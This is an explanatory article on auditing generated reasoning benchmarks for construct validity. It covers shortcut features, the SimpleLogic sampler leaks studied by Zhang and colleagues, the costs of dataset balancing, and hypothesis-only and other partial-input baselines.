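# Benchmark validity: auditing synthetic reasoning tests before trusting their scores

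## What a score on a synthetic reasoning test is meant to show

A synthetic reasoning test is a set of problems that a computer program generates along with their answers. Evaluators use such tests to measure some kind of reasoning in AI models, mostly large language models, such as following rules, planning, or finding a route through a graph. Each test is a benchmark, which *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) defines as a task and a metric that together represent a phenomenon of interest. In GSM8K, a widely used collection of school arithmetic problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to give short answers to word problems, and the metric is the share of answers that exactly match the key.

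A score on a synthetic reasoning test shows how well a model performed the task. Whether it also measures the phenomenon the test is meant to capture is a separate question. Kearns (2026) observes in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that researchers mostly report benchmark results as if they were capabilities. Of the 445 language-model benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 53.4% came with some evidence that the benchmark measured its phenomenon.

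A model can score high on a synthetic reasoning test without using the skill the test is named for. An audit checks for shortcuts that make this possible. It fails if it clears a model that used a shortcut, and equally if it wrongly flags a model that did the reasoning.

### Why evaluators generate problems

A *generator* is a program that samples problems and computes their answers, and an *instance* is one problem it produces. *DecompSR* (McPheat, Kaur and colleagues, 2025) describes a fairly typical generator for spatial reasoning. It takes a random walk of *k* steps on a two-dimensional grid, names each point, and turns each step into a sentence about where one point lies relative to the next, using one of roughly 20 templates per direction. The question asks where one named point lies relative to another. The answer, one of eight directions, follows from the walk. The user chooses *k*,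 which is the number of sentences a solver has to chain together, and the paper's tests used values from 1 to 100.

One attraction of this method is that it supplies fresh questions. *REASONING GYM* (2025), a library of generators, criticises existing benchmarks as fixed in size, quickly memorised or too noisy. Memorisation can raise scores considerably. Fodor (2025), in *Line Goes Up?*, reports that GPT-4, a model from 2023, got 65% of the physics questions in one science benchmark right when the questions were public and static, but 26% when a program generated new ones. Some of that gap may come from harder questions. A generator also supplies exact answers, so scoring needs no human or AI judge, and it makes difficulty adjustable. In *Reasoning Core* (2026), another suite of generators, a single number controls factors such as proof depth, the number of variables and plan length. An evaluator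 can raise it until a model starts to fail.

### Construct validity

Psychologists faced the gap between test scores and the skills they are meant to measure long before language models existed. Some tests can be checked against an obvious standard, as when scores on a multiple-choice spelling test are compared with how well people spell from dictation. Anxiety and reasoning ability have no standard that everyone accepts. A committee of the American Psychological Association, working from 1950 to 1954, introduced the term *construct validity* for such cases, and Cronbach and Meehl (1955) set out its logic in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*. The *construct* is the skill or trait that the test's makers want to measure, such as the ability to follow a chain of rules to its conclusion. Construct validity is how far the evidence supports interpreting the score as a measure of that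 construct. It is a property of the interpretation rather than the test, or as Cronbach and Meehl put it, "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences."

In one of their examples, which could come from a present-day audit, a test called Interpretation of Data measured reasoning skills, but its scores also depended heavily on a habit of answering "probably true" instead of "certainly true", whatever the item said. They also took up a distinction about coaching, under which a test still measures intellectual functioning if schoolwork improves along with the score, but measures it poorly if only the score rises.

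Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, described two ways a test score can misrepresent a skill. In construct-irrelevant variance, something unrelated to the skill affects the score. It can raise scores, for example when clues in an item's format give away the answer, or lower them, as when a test of subject knowledge requires so much reading that poor readers fail it. In construct underrepresentation, the test is too narrow and leaves out important parts of the skill.

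Tests of "reasoning" are especially prone to underrepresentation. In *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, Freiesleben (2026) cites the standard psychometric theory of human abilities, in which reasoning includes continuing sequences, solving syllogisms and planning, among other tasks. The theory also predicts how reasoning relates to neighbouring abilities such as working memory. No single generator covers all of this. Freiesleben therefore wants researchers to map these relations before they build any benchmark, and objects that asking only which inferences a score supports never settles what "reasoning" means. The objection seems right for broad claims, but it has less force for a construct as narrow as following a chain of rules, because the intended method can be written down in full.

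### One problem, two ways to solve it

Here is an invented instance. The nouns are nonsense, so knowledge of the world is no help.

- Every dax is a fep.
- Every zun is a kiv.
- Every blick is a lorp.
- Every wug is a dax.
- Every sarn is a blick.
- Every fep is a blick.

Max is a wug. Which follows from the rules: that Max is a blick, or that Max is a kiv?

The intended method starts from the fact that Max is a wug. Every wug is a dax, every dax is a fep, and every fep is a blick, so it takes three steps to conclude that Max is a blick. The other candidate, "kiv", can't be derived, because the only rule that ends in "kiv" starts from "zun", and no rule ends in "zun".

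"Blick" appears in three of the rules and "kiv" in one, so a solver that ignores the logic and picks the more frequent word also answers "blick". The count is a *shortcut feature*, a property of the instance that predicts the answer but plays no part in the intended method.

If an evaluator deletes the sentence "Max is a wug", the intended method cannot start, but counting works exactly as before. A *partial-input baseline* is the accuracy that remains over a whole test when an evaluator withholds something the intended method needs. Deleting the sentence is also a simple case of *ablation*, which means removing part of the input, or part of the model's own computation, to see whether the score depends on it.

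Alternatively, we can change "Every blick is a lorp" to "Every kiv is a lorp" and "Every sarn is a blick" to "Every sarn is a kiv", and leave everything else the same. This preserves the chain from "wug" to "blick" but swaps the counts to one for "blick" and three for "kiv", so counting now gives the wrong answer. The original and the altered version are a *matched pair*, two instances that differ only in the property under test. The altered version belongs to the *conflict subset*, the instances on which the shortcut feature points to the wrong answer.

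### From the score to the skill

Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, write the step from a score to a conclusion as M ∧ A → I, meaning that a measurement M, together with assumptions A, supports an inference I. The most modest inference is that the model would do about as well on further instances from the same source. This requires enough test instances, independent of the model and sampled independently from one distribution. A generator makes it easy to draw many such samples. If a model gets 92% of 1,000 instances right, its accuracy on the generator's whole output is probably within about 1.7 percentage points of that. Evaluators do not always generate that many. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) averages over 20 instances for most settings, which leaves a score near 50% uncertain by about 22 percentage points either way.

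Precision of this kind gives little information about the skill. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, argues that several descriptions of what a model can do may fit the same scored items, and that more items from the same narrow rule may not help distinguish them. Suppose a generator always made the correct candidate appear more often. The descriptions "follows the chain" and "counts the words" would then predict the same answer on every instance, however many were generated.

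To infer a model's reasoning skill from its score, an evaluator has to assume that the problems require that skill, that nothing else in them predicts the answer, that the answer key and scoring are right, and that the model has not learned patterns specific to the program that generated the problems.

Problems can fail to require the skill being tested even when every answer is correct. McPheat and colleagues note that loops in earlier spatial datasets could hide the true reasoning depth. The two ends of a ten-step walk that doubles back may be only two steps apart, so a model that can chain two sentences can solve what looks like a ten-step problem. The score is then evidence of a weaker skill than the label indicates. To avoid this, the walks that McPheat and colleagues generate never visit a point twice.

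If something else in the problem predicts the answer, as the word count does above, a high score has at least two explanations, and accuracy alone isn't enough to tell which is right. How much this matters depends on two reference points. The *chance level* is the accuracy of guessing, which includes always giving the most common answer. On yes-or-no questions, like those of the causal-reasoning test CLadder, it is 50% only if the two answers are equally common. The *shortcut baseline* is the accuracy of the best rule or simple model that uses only shortcut features. A score well above chance may still be no better than the shortcut baseline.

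An answer key can be wrong even when a program computed it. In *Reasoning Core*, a later paper, Sileo, Lacombe and Kachler (2026) checked their own collection of 50 generators, along with other collections, and found subtle mismatches among the problem as generated, its wording, the stored answer and the scoring. Such faults tend to hurt the models that reason best. If the key is wrong on 5% of instances, a model that follows every chain correctly scores 95%, and a model that has learned the key's mistakes can score higher.

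*Contamination* is the presence of test instances, or of other output from the same generator, in a model's training data. Fresh instances prevent a model from recalling particular answers, but Fodor points out that exposure to example problems also teaches it the benchmark's statistical regularities, which can raise its score without improving its general reasoning. This could happen with *REASONING GYM* and *Reasoning Core*, because developers use them to train models as well as to test them. The regularities a model learns in training still hold in new instances sampled the same way, which are *in-distribution*, but may fail in instances sampled differently, which are *out-of-distribution*.

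A contaminated score may still reflect real ability, however. Sileo and colleagues compared models trained on the output of their generators with models trained without it. In their main comparison, the generated problems raised average scores on DROP, LogiQA and ARC-Challenge, three benchmarks from outside the collection. By the old distinction about coaching, at least some of this practice improved more than test-taking.

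### Three claims to keep apart

When one of these assumptions fails, the score no longer supports the conclusion that the model has the skill, though the model may still have it. An auditor needs separate evidence that the test contains a shortcut, that the model uses it, and that the model cannot do the task without it.

A hypothetical test has 1,000 instances like the one about Max. The correct candidate appears more often than the wrong one in 900 of them and less often in the other 100. Guessing scores 50%, and always choosing the candidate that appears more often scores 90%. Two models each score 92%.

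| | 900 instances where counting works | 100 instances where counting fails | All 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model that follows the chain, with scattered slips | 828 right (92%) | 92 right (92%) | 920 right (92%) |
| Model that mostly counts | 900 right (100%) | 20 right (20%) | 920 right (92%) |

Counting achieves 90%, so the test contains a shortcut. An evaluator can show this without running either model, so it isn't evidence against one of them in particular. An audit that stopped here and dismissed every score of 92% would wrongly reject the score of the model that follows the chain.

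A model's behaviour on the conflict subset shows whether it uses the shortcut, since the two cases give very different scores, 92% and 20%. Looking at how a model arrives at its answers may also help. Some models write out their reasoning steps before the answer, which is called a *chain of thought*. Others may do the intermediate steps in their internal states instead, which is called *latent reasoning*, and a correct answer is then even weaker evidence of the method used. Claims about latent reasoning have rested partly on ProsQA, a published test whose problems have the same two-candidate form as the one about Max.

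Even the 20% does not show that the counting model is unable to follow a chain. Counting worked on nine instances in ten, and a model that can do both may still count. The evaluator would have to remove the shortcut, for example by making the two candidates equally frequent, and test again. A score of 95% on those instances would show that the model can do the task, while a score of 50% would be inconclusive evidence that it cannot, because models also fail for other reasons. One is a rigid answer format, which can be difficult in itself and which Bean and colleagues found in 21.1% of benchmarks.

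Published arguments sometimes move quickly from one of these claims to the next. Fodor cites an analysis in which BERT models, an early family of language models, judged whether one sentence follows from another mostly by the presence of words such as "all" and "some", and failed when those words didn't indicate the answer. This is good evidence that the BERT models used a shortcut. Fodor uses it, along with other studies, to argue that language models lack robust competence in many reasoning tasks. That conclusion needs a separate test for each model outside the original analysis.

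A failed check can have more than one explanation. Cronbach and Meehl listed three for any prediction that does not come true: the test does not measure the construct, the theory behind the prediction is wrong, or the experiment did not test the prediction properly. If a model's score falls after an evaluator rewrites the problems, the model may have relied on something the rewriting removed, but the rewriting may also have made the problems harder or introduced an error into the answer key.

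## How a problem generator leaks the answer

An auditor can find many shortcuts before testing any model by reading the program that generates the problems. If the program sets the answer last, the answer depends on everything chosen earlier, and some of those choices may predict it. If the program sets the answer first, it has to fit the rest of the problem around the answer and may leave clues to it. The first step of an audit is therefore to list the program's random choices in order and check whether knowing any of them would help someone guess the answer. In ProsQA the choice to check is how many links each candidate has, and in CLadder it is the sentence templates.

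In *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) generated the SimpleLogic logic problems in two orders and found that a model trained on problems generated in one order could fail badly on those generated in the other.

### SimpleLogic and a network that solves it

Each SimpleLogic problem gives some facts and rules about a person called Alice and asks whether one more adjective must apply to her. Suppose the only fact is that Alice is calm, and the rules are "if calm, then tidy", "if tidy, then proud" and "if tidy and brave, then loud". The intended method, *forward chaining*, goes through the rules in passes and adds every conclusion whose conditions it has already established. The first pass adds "tidy" and the second adds "proud". The third adds nothing, because no fact or rule supplies "brave", so the method stops. The answer is yes for "proud" and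 no for "loud".

Proving "proud" took two steps, so its *reasoning depth* is 2. When the answer is "no", depth is how far back a solver has to trace before every attempted proof fails. SimpleLogic problems have depths from 0 to 6. They use between 5 and 30 adjectives from a list of 150, and up to four times as many rules as adjectives. Each rule has one to three conditions and one conclusion, and the word "not" never appears.

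Zhang and colleagues wanted to know whether BERT could learn forward chaining from examples. They first worked out a set of weights by hand to check that BERT is large enough to do it. In their construction, the first layer sorts the text into facts and rules, and each later layer performs one step of forward chaining. Each adjective has its own vector as a signature. The attention mechanism, which lets one part of the text draw on another, matches each condition of a rule to conclusions with the same signature and copies over whether they have been proved. A proved condition is represented by a number between 0.8 and 1, and an unproved one by a number between 0 and 0.2. Every rule has three slots for conditions, and spare slots hold something that is always true. Three proved conditions therefore add up to at least 2.4, while one unproved condition keeps the sum at 2.2 or below, so a threshold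 between these values decides whether the conclusion follows.

A network with *n* layers can handle *n* − 2 steps in this way. The standard BERT has 12 layers, and the hand-built version solved every problem up to depth 10. So if a trained BERT fails at depth 6, its size is not the reason. But the construction does not show that training would find such weights, or even keep them. *Beyond Statistical Learning* (György, Lattimore and colleagues, 2025) describes a result by Van den Broeck, one of SimpleLogic's creators, on transformers, the type of network behind BERT and most language models. A transformer whose initial weights solve a logic problem exactly can lose that solution when it trains further on instances of the same problem.

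### Rules first or answers first

If every possible problem were equally likely to be sampled, over 99.99% of the sample would have the maximum of 30 adjectives and 120 rules, because large problems vastly outnumber small ones. To avoid this, Zhang and colleagues wrote two other samplers.

The *rule-first* sampler ("rule-priority" in the paper) picks the number of adjectives, then the number of rules, and fills in each rule at random. It also picks the facts and the question at random, and finds the answer last, by forward chaining.

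The *answer-first* sampler ("label-priority") arranges the adjectives in layers and flips a coin for each one to decide whether it is true of Alice. For each adjective above the bottom layer, it adds a rule whose conditions come from the layer below and have the same truth value as that adjective. It then adds random filler rules, except any that would derive a false adjective from true ones. The true adjectives in the bottom layer become the facts, and the sampler then picks a question whose answer the coin flips have already decided.

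An auditor can predict a leak from this second procedure with a short calculation. A filler rule has one, two or three conditions with equal probability. If half the adjectives are true, all of a rule's conditions are true with probability (1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8)/3, or about 29%. The sampler therefore discards about 29% of the filler rules that end in a false adjective and none of those that end in a true one, so a true adjective is the conclusion of about 1.4 times as many filler rules as a false one. Someone who counts the rules ending in the adjective asked about, without following any of them, has a better than even chance of guessing the answer.

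The discarding is necessary because some of the stored answers would otherwise be wrong. Every answer in the resulting data is correct, so checking the answer key would not detect the leak.

### Each model on the other sampler's problems

Zhang and colleagues used each sampler to generate 560,000 problems, 80,000 at each depth, and trained a separate BERT on each sampler's problems. The table gives each model's accuracy, in percent, on new problems from both samplers.

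| Trained on | Tested on | Depth 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-first | Rule-first | 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.7 | 99.3 | 98.3 | 97.5 | 95.5 |
| Rule-first | Answer-first | 99.8 | 99.8 | 99.3 | 96.0 | 90.4 | 75.0 | 57.3 |
| Answer-first | Rule-first | 97.3 | 66.9 | 53.0 | 54.2 | 59.5 | 65.6 | 69.2 |
| Answer-first | Answer-first | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.0 |

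At depth 6, the model trained on rule-first data gets 95.5% of new rule-first problems right but only 57.3% of answer-first problems. Forward chaining gives the correct answer however a problem was generated, so a model that had learned it would do about equally well on both kinds.

The third row of the table is evidence against the idea that the other sampler's problems are simply harder. The model trained on answer-first data has its lowest accuracy, 53.0%, at depth 2, and then improves as the problems get deeper. If it were running out of steps, it would get worse with depth. The rule-first model, in the second row, stays at 96% or above through depth 3. Zhang and colleagues conclude that BERT "has not learned to reason". That is right if reasoning means having the correct method for the whole problem space, but an auditor would have to add that the rule-first model does well on shallow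 problems from both samplers.

Training on both kinds of data did not fix the flaw. A model trained on the mixture scored 95.6% at depth 6 on new problems from the same mixture. Zhang and colleagues then adjusted the answer-first sampler slightly, so that problems tended to have more alternative proofs, and the score at depth 6 fell to 55.2%.

This happened even though both samplers can produce any SimpleLogic problem. An example from György and colleagues helps explain why covering the whole problem space guarantees so little. In it, pairs of random 50-bit binary numbers are labeled by whether the left number is at least as large as the right. A learner that has instead picked up the rule "the left number is larger" is wrong only when the two are equal, about once in 10<sup>15</sup> pairs. Every pair can occur and the two labels are about equally common, yet no feasible amount of data from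 this source, whether used for training or testing, would distinguish the two rules.

### Why more rules mean more yeses

SimpleLogic is *monotonic*, meaning that adding a rule never removes a conclusion. If we add random rules one at a time to a problem with fixed facts and a fixed question, the answer may change from no to yes, but it can never change back. The probability of a yes can therefore only rise with the number of rules. The same holds for facts, which are in effect rules without conditions. This pattern comes from monotonicity, not from careless wording or a coding error, and it would arise in any monotonic logic if the sampler drew its questions without regard to the answers.

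Let *X* be some quantity that one can compute from a problem, such as its number of rules. *X* leaks information about the answer if

Pr(answer = yes | *X* = *x*)

differs from the overall share of yeses for some value *x* that occurs in the data. If *X* also plays no part in the intended method, it is a shortcut feature. In the rule-first data, yes is the more common answer once a problem has more than about 40 rules, and among problems with 80 rules it is the answer to 92.7%. The number of rules predicts the answer in answer-first data as well, and under uniform sampling, but the curve has a different shape in each case. A model that has learned one curve will make mistakes on data that follows another, which is how Zhang and colleagues explain the failed transfer.

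Some shortcut features are harder to think of. A rule with three conditions is less likely to apply than a rule with one, so the average length of the rules also carries information. Zhang and colleagues express this as a *branching factor*:

branching factor = (number of facts + total length of all rules) / (number of facts + number of rules)

A problem's branching factor is the average length of its rules. The length of a rule is the number of adjectives in it, including the conclusion, and a fact counts as a rule of length one. A problem with 10 facts and 20 rules has a branching factor of (10 + 40)/30, or about 1.7, if every rule has one condition, and (10 + 80)/30, or 3, if every rule has three. In the rule-first data, the higher the branching factor, the less often the answer is yes.

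### The price of balancing

The simplest way to remove a leak is to delete problems until yes and no are equally common at every value of the feature. The rule-first data contained 2,322 problems with 80 rules each, and 92.7% of them had the answer yes. Keeping all of the roughly 170 problems with the answer no, and an equal number with the answer yes, leaves 339. At 38 rules the answers were already almost even, so 6,822 of 6,860 problems remained.

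Deletion on this scale creates another problem. Before balancing, problems with 38 rules outnumbered those with 80 by about three to one, and afterwards by twenty to one. To keep the original proportions, the evaluator has to generate many more problems at the start. If a share *p* of the problems at some value of the feature have the answer yes, the rarer answer makes up min(*p*, 1 − *p*) of them, and balancing keeps twice that share. The evaluator must therefore generate about

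1 / (2 min(*p*, 1 − *p*))

times as many problems as the final set needs. For 80 rules this is 1/(2 × 0.073), or about 6.8.

Combinations of features predict the answer better than any single feature does, and they take correspondingly more effort to account for. Zhang and colleagues worked through one example.

| Problems with | Share of yeses | Factor from the formula | Factor they report |
|---|---|---|---|
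| 15 facts | 90.8% | 5.4 | 5.5 |
| 15 facts and a branching factor of 2.65 to 2.75 | 97.5% | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| 15 facts, the same branching factor and 58 rules | 99.1% | 55.6 | 55.6 |

Balancing even a single feature completely would have taken too much computation. Zhang and colleagues estimated that balancing the number of rules up to 110 would require generating about 56 million problems, which would take 200 hours on a 40-core computer. They stopped at 80 rules, a range that includes 90% of the problems, and needed to generate only 5.6 million problems, which took 20 hours.

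They then trained a new BERT on the balanced data. At depth 6 it scored 68.1% on answer-first problems, compared with 57.3% for the model trained on the original data. Removing one shortcut feature helped, though the model was still far from solving these problems.

The balanced data also tests whether the original model used the number of rules. At depth 6, its accuracy fell 7.2 points, from 95.5% on ordinary rule-first problems to 88.3% on balanced ones. Zhang and colleagues say that only reliance on the number of rules can explain the fall. This seems too strong, because the model trained on balanced data, where the rule count was much less useful for predicting the answer, also did worse on the balanced problems, with 94.4% against 97.0%. The balanced set may just be somewhat harder, perhaps because balancing deletes many easy problems whose answer is yes. If so, difficulty accounts for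 about 2.6 of the 7.2 points, leaving roughly 4.6 for the rule count. The original model probably did use the shortcut, but an audit that attributed all 7.2 points to it would overstate its effect.

### Whether a generator can avoid leaks

Zhang and colleagues conclude that removing all such features from the data is computationally infeasible. Their figures support the narrower claim that deleting problems from a leaky sampler's output takes a great deal of computation. The factor of 55.6 applies to balancing one particular combination of values, however rare, and a rare combination adds little to a shortcut's accuracy. The features also overlap. If a problem has 15 facts and its rules are of average length, a branching factor of 2.7 implies about 85 rules.

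Changing the sampler can be much more efficient than deleting its output. György and colleagues generated their facts and rules first, as Zhang and colleagues had, but then chose the question differently. Half the time they asked about an adjective that was true, and otherwise about one that was false. *To See the Unseen* (Lazić, Fowl and colleagues, 2026) balances its questions the same way. For any set of facts and rules, yes and no are now equally likely. No quantity computed from the facts and rules alone can therefore predict the answer, whether that quantity is the number of facts, the number of rules, the branching factor or any combination of the three. This removes all the leaks in the table above without any oversampling.

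The method has limits. If the rules make every adjective true, the generator has no false one to ask about and must discard the problem. Selecting problems by depth afterwards could also reintroduce an imbalance. Features that involve the question remain, such as the number of rules that end in the adjective asked about. Still, the method is a counterexample to the view of Zhang and colleagues that a feature like the number of rules will leak in any dataset not built adversarially.

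*RobustLR* (2022), a test of whether models can handle small logical changes to a problem, uses negation to similar effect. Negation lets the generator control the split between true and false answers for each set of facts and rules. It can't control the share of "unknown", the third possible answer, so it generates extra sets and discards the lopsided ones.

Generators of graph problems also have leaks. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers to find the next step on a path through a network of one-way links. In a simple random graph, the goal is usually only one or two steps away, and a model trained on such graphs did poorly on longer searches, even at lengths that appeared in its training data. So they built a generator that starts with a path of a chosen length and adds side branches at least as long. When they read through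 their procedure, they noticed that the starting point would always be the only point with no incoming link, and that every other point would have exactly one. To remove these clues, they added a chain leading into the starting point and more points with varying numbers of links.

A model trained on the balanced graphs scored close to 100% on them, on the simple random graphs, and on a third, star-shaped kind. Saparov and colleagues traced the model's internal computation and, on almost all the examples they examined, found a search procedure in which each layer extends the set of points known to be reachable from each point. This is good evidence that a transformer can learn the intended method from generated data when the generator is built with care. However, a model trained on searches of up to 12 steps could manage 13 and 14 but no more, and fewer training runs succeeded as the graphs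 grew larger.

However, no generator can remove every statistical clue. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (Schwartz and Stanovsky, 2022) illustrates this with the function XOR, which takes two binary digits and gives 1 if they differ and 0 if they are the same. Neither digit alone predicts the result, so the data is balanced for single digits, but the two together determine it. Balancing the pairs as well would require adding examples with the wrong answer, which would leave nothing to learn.

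The same applies to logic problems. A complete description of a SimpleLogic problem determines its answer, so *p* is either 0 or 1 and the oversampling factor is infinite. Part of the growth from 5.5 to 55.6 may reflect this, since each added feature describes the problem more fully. A more realistic aim is to remove the features that a model could use in place of the intended method. *PetriBench* (2026) takes this approach with generated problems about Petri nets (diagrams in which tokens move between places according to fixed rules). It acknowledges that any generator produces a particular distribution that a model could exploit, and aims only to keep simple clues from working. A predictor that used only counts, such as the number of places and tokens, scored within about five percentage points of a trivial baseline on all six tasks. Matched pairs of problems go further for any feature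 that the evaluator can name in advance.

### When using a base rate is a fault

A model that can't finish a derivation still has to answer. If it has learned that problems with 80 rules usually have the answer yes, guessing yes is sensible. Schwartz and Stanovsky defend this kind of fallback for ordinary language, where speakers leave much unsaid. For example, someone who asks who the US president is, without giving a year, probably means the current one. A SimpleLogic problem states everything needed to solve it, so their argument does not apply directly, but a model with limited computation may have a similar reason to guess.

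Guessing distorts the score. Suppose a model correctly works out the answer to a random half of the problems with 80 rules and says yes to all the others. On the rule-first data it would score 50% plus 92.7% of the other 50%, or about 96%. On balanced data it would score 75%, though its ability is the same. Reading the 96% as a measure of derivation is a mistake in interpreting the score, whereas a model that let the number of rules override a derivation it had completed would itself be at fault.

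A model's weights may also contain a shortcut that its answers don't depend on. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, studied networks that decide which points in a graph are connected. They showed that, under certain assumptions, the weights of a simplified transformer split into two parts. One part follows links step by step. The other uses only the number of links each point has, which is a useful clue in typical random graphs. They then tested trained networks on graphs made of two separate chains, where the clue fails. Networks still gave perfect answers when the step-by-step part made up more than roughly 90% of the weights, measured by their squared size, even though some of the shortcut remained.

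Which part dominates depends on the training data. A network with *L* layers can follow at most 3<sup>*L*</sup> links. Training suppressed the shortcut when most training graphs were within that limit and strengthened it when a significant share were beyond it. An ordinary two-layer transformer trained on unrestricted random graphs was almost perfectly accurate on new graphs of the same kind, but its accuracy was close to zero on two separate chains. The measure was strict, since a 20-point graph counted as wrong if the network misjudged a single pair. Restricting the training data to graphs within the limit largely fixed the problem. Training on problems beyond the limit can't be the whole explanation for SimpleLogic, because the hand-built BERT could solve every problem there and the trained one learned shortcuts anyway.

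Newer models have done much better on SimpleLogic-style problems. György and colleagues trained a transformer on rule-first problems with written-out forward-chaining steps. It solved all 2,048 new rule-first problems and 99.9% of the answer-first problems, which shows that a model trained on one sampler's problems can transfer to the other's. The same kind of model trained without the written steps did much worse on both. The problems were smaller than those of Zhang and colleagues, with at most 20 adjectives and 40 rules. The questions were also balanced, so the experiment does not show whether written steps would protect a model from a strong leak in the number of rules.

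A model can fail to transfer for reasons other than the sampler. Lazić and colleagues trained small transformers on similar problems, also with written steps and balanced questions. The models did well on symbols they had seen in training, but the standard version failed when the test problems used new ones. This was partly because training had made the internal vectors for all the unused symbols nearly identical, so the model could hardly tell them apart. When the researchers kept the vectors fixed during training, the models could handle the new symbols. An auditor who had seen only the drop in accuracy might have wrongly blamed a shortcut in the rules.

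## Checking whether a rule that does no reasoning can match the score

After reading the generator's code for features that may give the answer away, the evaluator measures how many points those features are worth. To do this, the evaluator tries to score as high as possible without using the intended method, starting with rules that take a minute to write and ending with small trained models, which may also find clues that nobody noticed in the code. The best score reached this way is the shortcut baseline.

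### Predicting the answer from half the question

The check became well known in 2018 through work on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence, the hypothesis, follows from another, the premise. To build SNLI, a large dataset for this task, crowd workers read a photo caption, which served as the premise, and wrote three hypotheses: one definitely true given the caption, one that might be true, and one definitely false. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018), Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone, without the premises needed to do the task. It got 67.0% of the SNLI test set right, compared with 34.3% for always giving the most common label.

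The workers' habits explain the result. They often contradicted a caption by using words like "nobody" or saying that someone was sleeping. To write something that might be true, they tended to add a purpose or cause, which made the sentence longer. Gururangan and colleagues call such patterns *annotation artifacts*. These artifacts don't make any single example incorrect, so reading examples one by one would not reveal them.

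Problems generated by a program can have the same flaw. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) reports that hypothesis-only models beat always guessing the most common label on six of ten datasets. A program built one of the six, SPR, by using templates to turn existing linguistic annotations into sentence pairs. The hypothesis-only model scored 86.6% on SPR, against 65.4% for the most common label and 80.6% for the best published system. On DPR, another automatically converted dataset, the same method did no better than the most common label. Using a language model to word the problems does not solve this either. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that hypothesis-only classifiers also did well on sentences that language models had written.

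### Five baselines in order of effort

The simplest baseline always gives the most common answer, first for the whole test and then for each type of question. The second score can be much higher. Suppose half the questions in a test ask whether a route exists, and 80% of their answers are yes. The other half ask whether a route is blocked, and 80% of their answers are no. Giving the same answer to every question scores 50%, but answering yes to the first type and no to the second scores 80%. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (Brown, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern in VSI-Bench, a set of mostly template-based questions about videos of indoor scenes, where the answer to over half of the counting questions is 2.

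The next rules to check use a single feature. For problems like the one about Max, a rule might pick the candidate that appears more often, or the one that appears last. *Multi-Legal-Bench* (2026), a study of legal tests built from court records, used a rule that looks for the name of a possible answer in the first 1,500 characters of the text. On one task, this rule was right 96% of the time, compared with 50% for always giving the most common answer. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, studied tests in which a model reads the log of an AI agent's failed run and names the step where the agent went wrong. Always naming the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time. In their own data, most of the agents had given up, and by convention the label for such a run is the point where the agent gave up.

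Trying many rules raises the best score by luck alone. On 1,000 problems with two equally common answers, the best of 100 unrelated and useless rules will score about 54%. Naagarajan and Streif avoid this by choosing the best rule on a random half of the data, scoring it on the other half, and averaging over many such splits.

The third baseline is a partial-input model. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, describe the procedure in four steps:

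1. Decide which part of the input to keep.
2. Cut every training and test problem down to that part.
3. Train a new model from scratch on the reduced training problems.
4. Test it on the reduced test problems.

The training step matters because prompting an existing model shows only what it can already guess. Brown and colleagues gave the language model Qwen2-7B questions about images and videos without the images or videos. Before training, it scored 25.5 on the multiple-choice part of VSI-Bench and 24.2 on MMStar, a benchmark designed to require vision. Training on other questions from the same test added 13.6 points on VSI-Bench but only 5.4 on MMStar. Any model whose training data includes output from the generator can also learn these clues. When Brown and colleagues trained a video model on 10,000 questions made with VSI-Bench's templates, its score rose by 20.4 points with the video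 and by 18.8 points without it.

The fourth baseline, a word-sequence classifier, takes the whole problem as input but uses only counts of words and short word sequences, giving each a weight. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026), an audit of a fake-news dataset, recommends simple linear classifiers because an auditor can read the weights and reproduce the results exactly. It also says that if such a weak model scores nearly perfectly, high scores cannot be attributed to sophisticated inference. This goes slightly too far, since another model may still have reached the same score by reasoning.

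For the fifth baseline, the evaluator lists every surface feature that the code suggests, such as the number of rules, their average length and any numbers in the text, and trains a small model on those features. A random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, can pick up combinations of features that single-feature rules miss. It also shows which features its predictions depend on. When Brown and colleagues trained one to estimate object sizes in VSI-Bench, it relied almost entirely on the average size of the same kind of object in the other questions.

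How powerful the baseline model should be depends on what it sees. If the problem it sees lacks something the intended method needs, no model can carry out that method, so the evaluator should train the strongest model available. But a strong model that sees the whole problem might learn to follow the chain of rules, and its success would then not be evidence of a shortcut. The last two baselines therefore need models too simple to carry out the intended method.

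Partial-input results are harder to interpret when a test is about real things. Without seeing the images, GPT-4o (2024) correctly answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions in MMMU, a test that requires a lot of background knowledge. Training on the test's other questions hardly helped Qwen2-7B, so Brown and colleagues attribute most of GPT-4o's success to knowledge from its original training. Tests that use nonsense nouns largely avoid this problem.

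### Keeping related problems together

A trained baseline needs separate problems for training and testing. A generator can supply as many as necessary, but the published test may have quirks that newly generated problems lack. Brown and colleagues use cross-validation to find these quirks. They divide the test into five parts, called folds, train a model on four and test it on the fifth, and repeat until every problem has a prediction from a model that did not train on it.

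Generated problems often come in families, such as problems that share a sentence template, ask different questions about the same graph, or form a matched pair. If a family is divided between the training and test sets, the baseline may score well because it was trained on problems similar to the test problems. Assigning each family to a single fold prevents this. With five folds, 50 templates and 20 problems per template, each fold would get ten templates and all 200 of their problems. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) likewise keep all records of one task in the same fold.

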